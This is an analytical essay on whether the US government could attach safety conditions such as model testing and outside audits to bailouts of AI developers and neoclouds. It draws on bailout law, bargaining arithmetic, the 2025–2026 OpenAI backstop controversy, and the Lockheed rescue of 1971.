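# Conditional bailouts of AI companies and data centers as a means of safety governance

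## How a government rescue works and where its bargaining power comes from

A conditional bailout is government support that keeps a failing company or industry from collapse, on terms the recipient has to accept. In past rescues, most terms protected the public's money. If an AI company needed such support, the government could also ask for safety tests on its models, disclosure of risks, or access for outside inspectors. Whether it would get them depends on how badly the company needs the money and how much the government relies on the company.

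Several kinds of company could ask for a rescue. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general AI models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, rent out specialized AI computing capacity, which they often buy with debt. A data center may belong to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one asset and owe the debt on it. Some of this debt is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets.

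In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested, then backed away from, a federal backstop for AI infrastructure, meaning a promise of public money if private money fails (Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*). A year later, members of Congress were drafting resolutions against any rescue.

### Forms of support

After many US savings and loan institutions collapsed in the 1980s, the legal scholar Cheryl Block proposed defining a bailout as government help whose purpose is to keep an enterprise in financial distress from failing (*Overt and Covert Bailouts*, 1992). This purpose separates a bailout from an ordinary subsidy such as a research tax credit, which the government gives to healthy and distressed firms alike because it wants more research.

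The simplest form of rescue is a loan of public money. The government can also guarantee a private loan, promising to repay the lender if the borrower does not. The lender then has little reason to worry about default and can charge much less interest. A guarantee may cost the public nothing if the borrower repays and its fees cover the administrative costs. Block still counts it as a bailout because the government has taken a risk that commercial lenders refused.

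The government can also buy shares, which bring votes and a claim on later profits. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures bank deposits, rescued Continental Illinois, it took 80% of the bank and chose the new managers. A lighter option is a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Warrants give taxpayers part of any recovery but no say in the meantime. A golden share may be worth almost nothing as an investment, but it lets the government veto specified decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer.

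Another form of rescue is an asset purchase, in which the government buys something the company cannot sell elsewhere at a tolerable price, such as bad loans or, in AI, chips and buildings. The company gets cash, and the government gets control over the asset, but not over the company unless the contract grants it.

The last form of rescue is a bankruptcy loan. Under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. A stay stops creditors from collecting, and for an initial 120 days only the company may propose a plan. It still needs cash to pay staff and suppliers, which a debtor-in-possession loan can supply. The company usually repays this loan before its older debts. The lender has a strong bargaining position because without the loan the company may have to close before it can agree on a plan. Chapter 11 also allows a section 363 sale,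 in which the court approves a sale of the company's assets largely free of its old debts.

### Overt and covert bailouts

Block distinguishes between overt and covert bailouts. Direct aid, loans and guarantees are overt because everyone can see who receives the help and why. A covert bailout helps a company through a tax break, relief from a regulation, or a barrier against foreign competitors. One of her examples is from 1983, when the Reagan administration raised tariffs and set quotas on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimeters. The proclamation did not mention Harley-Davidson, the only US company then making such engines.

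Block thinks covert bailouts are worse than open ones. Opponents may not notice a special provision inside a long bill. Legislators who want to hide the beneficiary tend to draft the relief too broadly, so it costs more than necessary, and the cost may never appear in the budget. Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, a summary of her later research, adds examples from the years after 2008, such as expanded tax credits and generous readings of tax rules by the Internal Revenue Service.

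Tariffs and tax changes are also less suited than loans to imposing safety conditions. A company that receives a loan signs an agreement, and officials can write safety requirements into it. A tariff or tax change usually benefits every eligible firm without requiring a commitment in return.

*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by the AI industry critics Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, applies the covert bailout label to a permitting bill that the Senate has passed. They object that data-center developers would not have to pay upfront for the grid upgrades they cause. Utilities would only have to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" of recovering the cost, and the owner of record is often a shell company. That may be a good argument against the bill, but the label is a stretch. Block's definition requires that the help aim at preventing failure, and easier permits would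 help Google as much as a neocloud about to default. She allows for bailouts with mixed motives, so whether the bill qualifies depends on what its sponsors intended, which is hard to prove.

### Before, during and after the loan

Officials can require the company to meet a condition before it receives any money. A condition has the most force at this stage, since a company that fails to comply gets nothing, but the company also has the least time to meet it. A developer with two weeks of cash left can hand over existing test results or sign a contract with an outside assessor, but it cannot build a security program in that time.

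A covenant is a promise in the loan contract that binds the borrower while the loan is outstanding. After its 1979 rescue, the carmaker Chrysler had to send regular reports to a federal board, which could declare the whole debt due if the company broke its conditions. Covenants can cover work that takes time, such as testing each new model before release. The penalty is weak because calling in the loan of a company that cannot repay it brings on the collapse that the rescue was supposed to prevent, and both sides know this when the company misses a deadline.

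Some duties can outlast the loan, but they need a separate legal basis, such as a separate contract, a golden share, or a statute. A clawback, a rule that makes a recipient pay aid back if it breaks a condition, can also run for years after the last payment. If the drafters provide none of these, the borrower's obligations end when it repays the loan.

The usual conditions in a rescue come from commercial lending. Drawing on a 1984 report by the Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, Block lists concessions from creditors, workers and others with a stake in the firm, some control over its major contracts and plans, collateral, and payment for the risk. These all make it more likely that the government gets its money back. Safety testing mostly doesn't improve the odds of repayment, and it uses cash and staff time at a company that is short of cash. A government that insists on it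 may have to settle for a lower fee or fewer warrants.

### The company's side of the bargain

A company compares the rescue with its outside option, the best deal it can get if it refuses the government's offer. Write V for the value of the aid, C for the cost of complying with the conditions, and O for the value of the outside option. The company accepts if

V − C ≥ O.

The government can therefore ask for at most V − O. Once the loan is running, the company leaves early if the remaining cost of the conditions exceeds the remaining value of the aid.

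In a hypothetical example, a neocloud needs to borrow $10 billion for five years and will repay all of the principal at the end. Private lenders want 14% interest a year, but with a government guarantee it would pay 5%. The guarantee saves nine percentage points, which is $0.9 billion a year, or $4.5 billion over the life of the loan before discounting. A rate of 14% is plausible. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report that yields on some CoreWeave bonds approached 18% in November 2026.

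Suppose a sovereign wealth fund now offers the same loan at 9% with no safety conditions. That offer is worth $2.5 billion compared with borrowing at 14%, so O rises from zero to that amount and the government's room to bargain shrinks from $4.5 billion to $2 billion. If the safety conditions cost the company $0.2 billion a year, it still signs. Two years later, credit is cheaper and the company can borrow privately at 6%.

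| Situation | Best private rate | Saving still to come | Cost of conditions still to come | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing, no rival offer | 14% | $4.5 billion | $1.0 billion | Accepts |
| At signing, with the rival offer | 9% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Accepts |
| Two years in, cheaper credit | 6% | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Repays early |

For the borrower, conditions that cost $0.2 billion a year on a $10 billion loan are equivalent to two extra points of interest. This company is therefore effectively paying 7%, and it will refinance as soon as another lender offers a lower rate. Discounting makes all the sums smaller but does not change any of these choices, because the savings and the costs both arrive evenly over time. In 2009, several large banks repaid their rescue money early, when the terms had become more of a burden than the money was worth. An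 early-repayment fee can discourage refinancing, but here it would have to exceed $0.3 billion, and the company would count the risk of paying it as part of C when it first decided whether to sign.

C is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to estimate. A safety test may cost very little compared with the revenue a company loses if a failed test delays a product. A condition that the company would have met anyway adds no cost, but it also has no effect.

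If no one will lend to a company, its alternative to a government rescue is often bankruptcy, which affects creditors and shareholders differently. Chapter 11 may keep the business running, and a creditor who objects to the reorganization plan must receive at least what a liquidation would have paid. Shareholders are paid after creditors and may get nothing. A board that answers to shareholders might therefore accept harsh conditions to avoid bankruptcy, even if the business would survive it.

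A company could bargain better by claiming to have other offers, but to qualify for help it has to show that it has none. Block would make applicants first try a private workout or chapter 11, or prove that neither could succeed, and would help only those that would otherwise fairly clearly collapse. Except in extreme cases, she would also turn away firms that caused their own trouble or could have bought private insurance. The 1971 law used to rescue the aircraft maker Lockheed limited loan guarantees to borrowers who could not get credit elsewhere on reasonable terms. Rules like these save public money and help officials judge how much they can ask for.

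### What the rescue costs the government

The government's expected loss on a guarantee is the probability of default, times the share of the principal it would lose in a default, times the principal. If the neocloud has a 20% chance of defaulting within five years, and the government would lose 60% of the principal in a default, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $1.2 billion. Fees and warrants can offset some of that.

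This is $3.3 billion less than the $4.5 billion that the guarantee saves the company, but the difference is not necessarily a net gain. For expected losses alone to explain the gap between the 14% that private lenders asked for and 5%, the chance of default would have to be roughly 75%. Lenders may have been panicking, they may have wanted extra pay for a loan that would go bad in the middle of a slump, or the official estimate of 20% may have been too low. To the extent that the lenders were right, the company's saving is a cost that taxpayers have taken over from them.

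Each percentage point that safety conditions add to the chance of default raises the government's expected cost by $60 million, which is modest if the conditions do any good.

The government has to weigh the expected loss on a rescue against the cost of doing nothing. When a large employer fails, tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises. Block says a rescue looks prudent, at least in the short run, when failure would cost the government more than the rescue. She adds that this comparison leaves out the unfairness to competitors who managed without help and the lesson other firms will draw.

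### The credibility problem

Suppose the neocloud's failure would cost the public $5 billion, while a rescue has an expected loss of $1.2 billion. Refusing to help would then be $3.8 billion worse than helping, and the company's managers can calculate this as well as the Treasury can. If they accept the money but reject the safety conditions, the government must either drop the conditions or take the larger loss. The government therefore has little bargaining power if it cannot let the company fail.

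The company's position still has weaknesses. Its managers would lose their jobs in a collapse and its shareholders would lose their investment, so they are also partly bluffing. The result depends on which side can better withstand a breakdown in the talks. Anything that makes the company's failure less damaging helps the government, such as a plan to keep the data centers running under a new owner while the old company goes through bankruptcy.

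Advocates of conditional rescues face a difficulty, because a stronger case for a rescue makes the government's threat to refuse one less credible. The Open Markets Institute argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the US economy, and that its collapse would not spread through the financial system as a banking collapse does. If so, the government could credibly refuse a rescue and demand a great deal in return for agreeing to one, but it would also have little reason to agree.

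Politicians have tried to solve the problem by promising to end bailouts. One stated aim of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, was "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts". *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2016) quotes this line alongside a similar assurance from President Obama. *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert* (Martin, 2012) reports Block's view that such pledges "simply are not credible", even in a statute, because sooner or later some failure will look too devastating to allow. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block expects indirect rescues to continue even if open ones are banned.

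The AI pledges of late 2026 have the same weakness, since a Congress facing a crash can quickly vote for a rescue anyway. Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution in October urging the government not to rescue insolvent AI firms, and Senator Adam Schiff planned one for the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The House text is nonbinding. The Revolving Door Project went further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asking Democrats to reject public funds for the industry "under any circumstance". Such pledges do make a rescue politically harder, which may have some value.

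Block (2012) favors setting fair and open criteria for rescues in advance. Casey and Posner describe the 2008 rescues as ad hoc and politicized, and officials working to a deadline are unlikely to draft good safety conditions from scratch. Conditions fixed by statute would also be harder to bargain away, because the officials negotiating the rescue could not waive them. When the Comptroller General proposed guidelines in 1984, the Commerce Department objected that writing them "leaves the impression that such aid is inevitable" and would encourage firms to look to the government for help.

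### Moral hazard and the soft budget constraint

The Commerce Department was worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Normally the fear of failure restrains managers, who may lose their jobs, and investors, who demand higher returns from riskier firms and at some point refuse to invest. The prospect of a rescue makes both groups less cautious. Block notes that people in the savings and loan industry arguably saw the crisis coming but kept taking risks because they assumed the government would have to step in.

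The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in socialist economies, where state-owned firms could run losses year after year because the state covered them. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must live on what it earns and can borrow on its merits. The constraint is soft if the firm can count on someone else to cover any shortfall. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) also apply the idea to market economies and compare it with other problems of commitment over time.

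A second rescue shows the commitment problem most clearly. Suppose the government has lent $10 billion to a data-center project that then stalls. Another $3 billion would finish the project and let the government recover $5 billion; without it, the government recovers nothing. It now makes sense to spend the $3 billion, although nobody would have agreed at the start to spend $13 billion to get back $5 billion. Managers who foresee the second payment have less reason to prevent the stall. They also have less reason to honor a safety covenant, because the government now has $10 billion at stake and will be reluctant to punish them.

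Conditions reduce moral hazard but cannot easily remove it. In the neocloud example, the guarantee is worth $4.5 billion to a company with no other offer, and the conditions cost it $1 billion. The company ends up $3.5 billion better off than the private market would have left it, and a company that expects such a rescue will borrow more aggressively than one that doesn't. To remove the whole gain, the government would have to impose conditions costing $4.5 billion, and the company would then have no reason to sign.

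A rescue can save a company without encouraging more risk-taking if the shareholders lose nearly everything and the managers lose their jobs. Safety conditions do not discourage it in the same way. A requirement to admit outside testers may annoy a developer's engineers, but it takes nothing from the private credit fund that lent too freely, so the fund will lend just as freely next time.

Lenders who expect a rescue also weaken the government's bargaining position before talks begin. Block cites a 1991 finding by congressional auditors that creditors of enterprises with federal ties, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, behaved as if the government had insured them, though it had no legal duty to protect them. If AI lenders come to think the same way, they will charge lower interest. In the example, the rival offer at 9%, which cut the government's bargaining room by more than half,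 might come from a fund that is counting on the government to step in later. Loose talk of a backstop can encourage such offers even if no official ever agrees to one.

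## The dispute over a federal backstop for AI companies

The public argument over a federal backstop for AI companies began on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event about the difficulty of financing chips. She said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer checked that she was talking about a federal backstop for chip investment.

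Friar's stated reasons for wanting a guarantee were that it would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that the buyer can borrow. If lenders would normally finance 70% of a $10 billion chip purchase, but 90% with a federal guarantee, the buyer would have to put in $1 billion of its own money instead of $3 billion. That helps a company that is short of capital, but its owners also have much less to lose if the chips are a bad investment.

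She said that the White House regularly asked OpenAI for its view of the sector, but that there was nothing to announce.

### The denials

That evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop" and that the word had "muddied the point", the conservative outlet Blaze Media reported. She wrote that she had meant that building industrial capacity takes both private companies and government. The correction does not fit the transcript well, since the interviewer had given her a chance to take the word back and she had confirmed it. OpenAI may still have made no request, since a finance chief can like an idea that her company has not formally proposed.

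The next morning David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. He added that the administration did want to make permitting and power generation easier, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI*. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer later called this kind of help a covert bailout, so Sacks and his critics disagree mainly about whether to call the administration's actions a bailout, and less about what those actions are.

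OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted his own denial the same day, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) reports that he was open to governments building and owning computing capacity for their own purposes, and to their guaranteeing loans for chip factories in the United States. OpenAI had taken part in discussions about the factory guarantees.

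Altman also had to explain his remark that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" for AI. In his post, he limited this to catastrophes such as a nationwide AI-driven cyberattack. His words as quoted by Common Dreams were broader, because he was talking about the size of AI's economic impact and made a comparison with past financial crises. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that OpenAI might already be discussing loan guarantees with the administration.

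On November 7, anonymous officials said the administration was neither planning nor considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Because the statement was anonymous and concerned only current plans, it does not commit anyone to refusing a backstop later.

Weeks later Sacks posted that AI-related investment made up half of US economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute treats this as an early hint that the industry will want a bailout. On November 6 Sacks was thinking of one developer failing while its rivals carry on, so the post does not contradict his earlier promise. But his argument did not cover a case in which all of them are in trouble at once, when the pressure for a rescue would be greatest.

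### What OpenAI had asked for

Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI sent a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote mostly about electricity and manufacturing and requested several kinds of financial support for different recipients.

| Support | Recipients |
|---|---|
| A wider tax credit for advanced manufacturing | Chip suppliers, makers of grid equipment and AI servers, and AI data centers |
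| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers, especially of metals, chip inputs and grid equipment |
| Federal loans and grants | Builders of power lines |
| A federal reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw chip materials | Domestic producers, who would gain a reliable buyer |

The loan guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers, so they do not contradict Altman's denial. But the letter also lists data centers for the tax credit, which is worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If the whole cost of a $10 billion data center qualified, the owner would receive $3.5 billion that never had to be repaid, compared with the $4.5 billion value of the guarantee in the previous section's neocloud example. Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees, but a reader could easily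 have taken it as a refusal of public money in general.

Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) was roughly right to report that OpenAI rejected guarantees while lobbying for broader subsidies. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), writing that OpenAI had asked for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its commercial data centers. Lehane did mention that law, but as a source of money for manufacturers. Cheaper electrical transformers would help OpenAI too, but subsidizing their production is very different from guaranteeing the company's debts.

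Warren had better evidence in an older document. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the same White House office for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to help companies build AI infrastructure, as Warren (2026) noted in a later letter to Altman. Those companies include OpenAI's data-center partners, so this request is much closer to the support that Altman said he did not want.

In his letter, Lehane also proposed that developers who volunteer to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, be protected from state laws on frontier model safety. He did not tie the subsidies to any safety commitment. If Congress accepted his proposal and the government later rescued a participating company, requiring only cooperation with the center would gain nothing, because the company would already have agreed to cooperate in return for relief from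 state law.

### Warren's questions

In her first letter, sent to Sacks and another White House official on November 18, Warren asked for a commitment not to prop up AI companies at workers' expense. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. OpenAI's many deals with suppliers are consistent with such a plan, but also with a need for more computing power than it can pay for. The deals weaken the government's bargaining position whatever the motive.

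Sacks had not replied when she wrote to Altman on January 28, 2026. She pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected them for the industry. The distinction is important because OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. A guarantee for those partners' debts would keep OpenAI supplied with computing power without requiring it to sign a government contract or agree to any conditions.

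Warren does not oppose public support in principle. She calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, and she asked Altman whether OpenAI would share any resulting gains with taxpayers. She did not ask about safety testing in either letter. At this stage the dispute was about how losses and profits would be divided between taxpayers and the companies.

### From guarantees to public shares

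In 2026 the discussion turned to federal ownership. Altman offered the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, and the administration considered it, according to an opinion piece in Townhall (2026). At the $840 billion valuation that the Open Markets Institute gives for early 2026, that stake would be worth $42 billion. Horowitz reports that Trump later also floated a federal stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

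Conservative critics dislike the idea for two reasons. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that it would concentrate more power in Washington. Townhall worries that a government that owns part of a company will not let it fail.

The government would have little financial reason to protect a 5% stake in OpenAI. If a rescue added $100 billion to the value of the company's shares, the Treasury's holding would gain $5 billion and the other shareholders would gain the rest. The political pressure could be stronger, since a president who had announced the stake as a good deal for the public would not want it to become worthless. Lenders might also see the stake as a sign of federal protection and charge OpenAI less, which would improve its alternatives to a conditional bailout. The stake would give the government at most a small share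 of the votes, so it could not order a safety test or delay a model's release unless a separate agreement gave it that right.

### Congress and the Treasury in late 2026

Casar and Waters, who sponsored the October House resolution against AI bailouts, want failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, with any public help going to workers, consumers and retirement savers. The conservative outlet Townhall welcomed this, arguing that investors examine a company's value more carefully when they expect no bailout.

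The term "ordinary bankruptcy" leaves unclear whether the government may lend to a bankrupt company. In a credit panic, private lenders may not provide the loan that a company needs to get through chapter 11. General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy in 2009 with government loans. If a neocloud needed the same, supporters of the resolution would have to decide whether the loan counts as the kind of bailout they oppose.

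The resolution is nonbinding, but its sponsors' party will soon be in a position to act on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, following the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Any new law needed for a rescue in 2027 will have to pass this Congress.

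Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mostly tried to calm investors. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that at a closed conference in New York on October 21 he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk. The Taiwanese report *AI泡沫風險？* (UDN) adds that he rejected a comparison with Pets.com, which went public shortly before the dot-com crash. He argued that very smart people believed in the technology and had 99% of their wealth in their companies. Investing that much of their own wealth shows that they are sincere, but many founders whose companies failed were sincere too.

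A week later, Bessent told CNBC that the administration was watching AI financing closely. He said neoclouds were paying high interest rates but were only a small part of the industry, according to *Bộ trưởng Tài chính Mỹ trấn an lo ngại* by the Vietnamese agency Bnews. On November 22, after a week of falling share prices, an interviewer asked him whether Nvidia's financing of its own customers could have ripple effects. He said no, citing Nvidia's profits and the demand for its chips, according to CBS News' transcript, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation"* (2026).

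A treasury secretary has good reason to sound calm during a sell-off whatever he thinks, so these remarks are weak evidence about the risk. They would still be awkward for him if he later asked Congress for money to prevent a financial collapse.

On December 3, administration officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A bailout condition that repeated these voluntary commitments would be useful only if it made them binding or kept them in force when a company ran short of cash.

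### Whether AI is too important to fail

The Open Markets Institute finds that governments usually justify bailouts with claims about a company's importance and its worthiness. A company may be important because it is too big to lose, has strategic value, or would bring down others if it collapsed. It is worthy if it is basically sound or the innocent victim of an outside shock.

Most AI companies would have a weak case that they deserve a bailout. They chose to build this quickly and with borrowed money, and a loss of investor confidence in that choice is not an outside shock like a pandemic. Some could argue that they are financially sound. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of only $693 million, according to Townhall's account of its filing. But a company that close to breaking even should also find it easier to raise private money.

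Supporters of public help rely more on AI's strategic importance. Friar described AI as almost "a national strategic asset" and spoke of competition with China. Lehane wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. That gap is a reason to build power plants, but it does not show that any particular developer has to survive.

The Open Markets Institute replies that AI has no strategic importance, and blames hype for the belief that it does. This is the least convincing part of its case. The White House statement of December 3 said that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", a reassurance that governments do not usually need to give about an unimportant technology.

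Even if AI is very important, rescuing an AI company can be unnecessary because the technology can outlast the company. The chips, buildings and trained models still exist after a bankruptcy, and another developer can buy them and hire the staff. This is roughly what Sacks had in mind when he said that others would take a failed company's place.

His argument works less well in a slump that hits the whole industry. Potential buyers would be short of cash too, and researchers might leave before a court approved a sale. The government would probably resist selling to foreigners. In November 2026 Trump threatened heavy penalties on American companies that build data centers abroad, because he feared China would take them. If domestic buyers lack cash and foreign buyers are unwelcome, the government may be the only bidder left.

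In a slump, the government could instead buy the company's assets cheaply, in line with Altman's own suggestion that governments own computing capacity. The country would keep the chips while the old shareholders lost their money, so there would be less moral hazard than in a rescue of the company. The main weakness of this plan is that, to keep a frontier developer working, the government would also have to retain its researchers, who can quit.

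### Whether a collapse would spread

Bank failures are dangerous because banks lend for years but owe depositors money on demand. When depositors rush to withdraw, a bank has to sell assets quickly, which lowers the price of those assets and makes other banks that hold them look weaker. The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies do not pose a comparable danger. Albergotti (2025), who is friendlier to the industry, agrees in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* and adds that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

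OpenAI has no depositors. But Silicon Valley learned to tolerate failure from start-ups funded mostly by shareholders, who could absorb the losses. Much of the AI boom is funded by debt, so the danger is that lenders will take heavy losses. If private credit funds and insurers lose enough on data centers, they may stop lending to companies outside AI.

The size of this danger depends on who holds the debt, and the critics weaken their own case on this point. The Open Markets Institute complains that poor disclosure and lightly regulated lenders make the risk hard to measure. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer warn that the Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier in 2026 to package risky AI debt and sell it throughout the financial system. If they are right about this, nobody can be very confident that a collapse would stay contained.

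Even so, contagion is a better argument for supporting lenders than for rescuing developers. The government could lend to sound institutions that were short of cash and let the companies that overbuilt go bankrupt. This would be less useful for safety governance, because the institutions receiving the loans, such as insurers, have no frontier models to test.

A collapse could also hurt the economy without financial contagion. The Open Markets Institute reports that eight technology companies were worth $22 trillion in March 2026, or 36% of the S&P 500, and that about 60% of Americans own shares. If those eight companies lost a third of their value, shareholders would be $7.3 trillion poorer. If shareholders then cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, that would take about $220 billion out of the economy, or around 0.7% of annual US output. The effect could be smaller because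 foreigners own some of the shares.

Sacks's recession warning also concerns lost investment. Economic growth depends on the yearly change in spending. In an economy growing by 2%, with AI investment supplying half of that growth, growth would fall to 1% if AI investment stopped rising. A recession would require AI investment to fall, or losses to spread to other parts of the economy. The one-half figure may also overstate the damage if it ignores imports. Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chip production at 97%, so some of the lost spending would have gone to Taiwan.

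A recession is possible, but a rescue would be poorly suited to preventing it, because saving a company that has built too many data centers does not give it a reason to order more. To keep investment rising, the government would have to keep paying for new construction that private investors no longer wanted. Interest-rate cuts and unemployment benefits would reach more of the people who lost income, and the government could withdraw them when the economy recovered.

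### Refusing a rescue or preparing terms

The Revolving Door Project's case for refusing any rescue is partly about elections. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that the party can build a lasting majority after an AI crash, but only if it refuses to bail out the industry. Their argument bears on the credibility problem, because a threat to let a company fail is more believable from politicians who expect to win votes by carrying it out. It does not show that refusal would be good for the economy.

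Others would allow government support on terms that benefit the public. Warren takes this position on credits and guarantees, and her letters cite *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*, an article by Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute. If the title is right, a pledge against future bailouts comes too late for the aid companies already receive, and the government should at least ask for something in return. But the government has limited bargaining power, and demanding a share of the gains, as Warren does, would leave less of it for safety conditions.

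The case for preparing terms in advance depends on how much doing so raises the chance of a rescue. Suppose the chance is 30% if nobody prepares and 35% if Congress writes conditions beforehand. Preparing is worthwhile if the conditions reduce the net harm of a rescue by more than one-seventh, since 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. If preparation raised the chance to 60%, the conditions would have to cut the harm by more than half. Advocates of refusal have to believe that preparation makes a rescue much more likely, or that safety conditions would achieve very little.

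## Conditions written into a loan guarantee: Lockheed in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979

Congress rescued Lockheed and Chrysler by guaranteeing loans from private banks, and it wrote terms for each rescue into a statute before the banks made the guaranteed loans. The Lockheed statute left most of the terms to a small board of officials, while the Chrysler statute fixed many of them itself, including the dollar amount that workers had to give up.

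### The Lockheed guarantee

Lockheed ran short of cash while developing its TriStar airliner. Disputes over military contracts had cost it $484 million, and in February 1971 Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went into receivership. The British government would not promise the engines without an assurance that Lockheed would build the plane, according to *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress under the Comptroller General. Rough estimates at the time were that a Lockheed bankruptcy would eliminate 60,000 jobs.

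President Nixon wrote in his *Statement About Legislation To Provide Emergency Loan Guarantees for Major Business Enterprises* (1971) that his administration had first sought a bill for Lockheed alone. He accepted a general one, hoping it would provide a procedure for later cases. Congress narrowly passed the *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* in August 1971. No other company applied for help under it, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*.

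The 1971 act let a board guarantee up to $250 million of loans. Its members were the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, who decided by majority vote. They had to find that Lockheed could not borrow elsewhere, that its failure would seriously hurt the economy or employment, nationally or in one region, and that the company could reasonably be expected to repay. While a guaranteed loan was outstanding, Lockheed could not pay dividends on its common stock or repay its other debts to the same banks without the board's permission.

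In return for the guarantee, the banks also had to give the government first claim on Lockheed's collateral if the company failed. The rescue package combined $250 million of guaranteed loans with $400 million of older bank credit on new terms. If, for example, Lockheed had collapsed owing both sums in full, with collateral worth $300 million, the government would have paid the banks $250 million under the guarantee and then taken the first $250 million of the collateral. The banks would have had $50 million left to cover their other $400 million.

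Each time Lockheed wanted to draw money, its banks had to give the Board ten days' notice and certify that the company was not in default. Lockheed had to submit a plan for spending the money. The Board could inspect any company documents related to repayment or the government's financial protection, and the act directed GAO to audit the company's books. None of these terms concerned how Lockheed won its orders, and a careful commercial lender would have wanted most of them.

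### The bribery disclosures

In July 1975 Lockheed disclosed that it had paid about $147 million to foreign sales consultants since 1970. It knew or suspected that about $24 million of this had reached foreign officials and political organizations. These figures come from *New Lockheed Policy to Prevent Questionable Foreign Marketing Practices* (Staats, 1977), a report by the Comptroller General.

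The Board had held its inspection rights for almost four years without noticing. Its chairman, Treasury Secretary William Simon, told senators in August that the Board was "disturbed" by this failure, according to *Monday August 25, 1975* (1975), a digest of that day's New York Times reports. The Board still renewed $30 million of Lockheed's guaranteed loans, bringing the total to $195 million, as The Press' *Lockheed Warned* (1975) reported.

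The bribes had not obviously made Lockheed less likely to repay. Its foreign sales had grown from $146 million in 1970 to $650 million a year, and Time's *Lockheed's Defiance* credited them with helping the company survive. A lender that cares only about repayment has little reason to look into payments that bring in orders. Once the payments became public, foreign governments might cancel those orders, so the Board had a financial reason to prefer that the details stay secret. A lender to an AI company would be in much the same position if a safety test showed that the company's best-selling model was dangerous.

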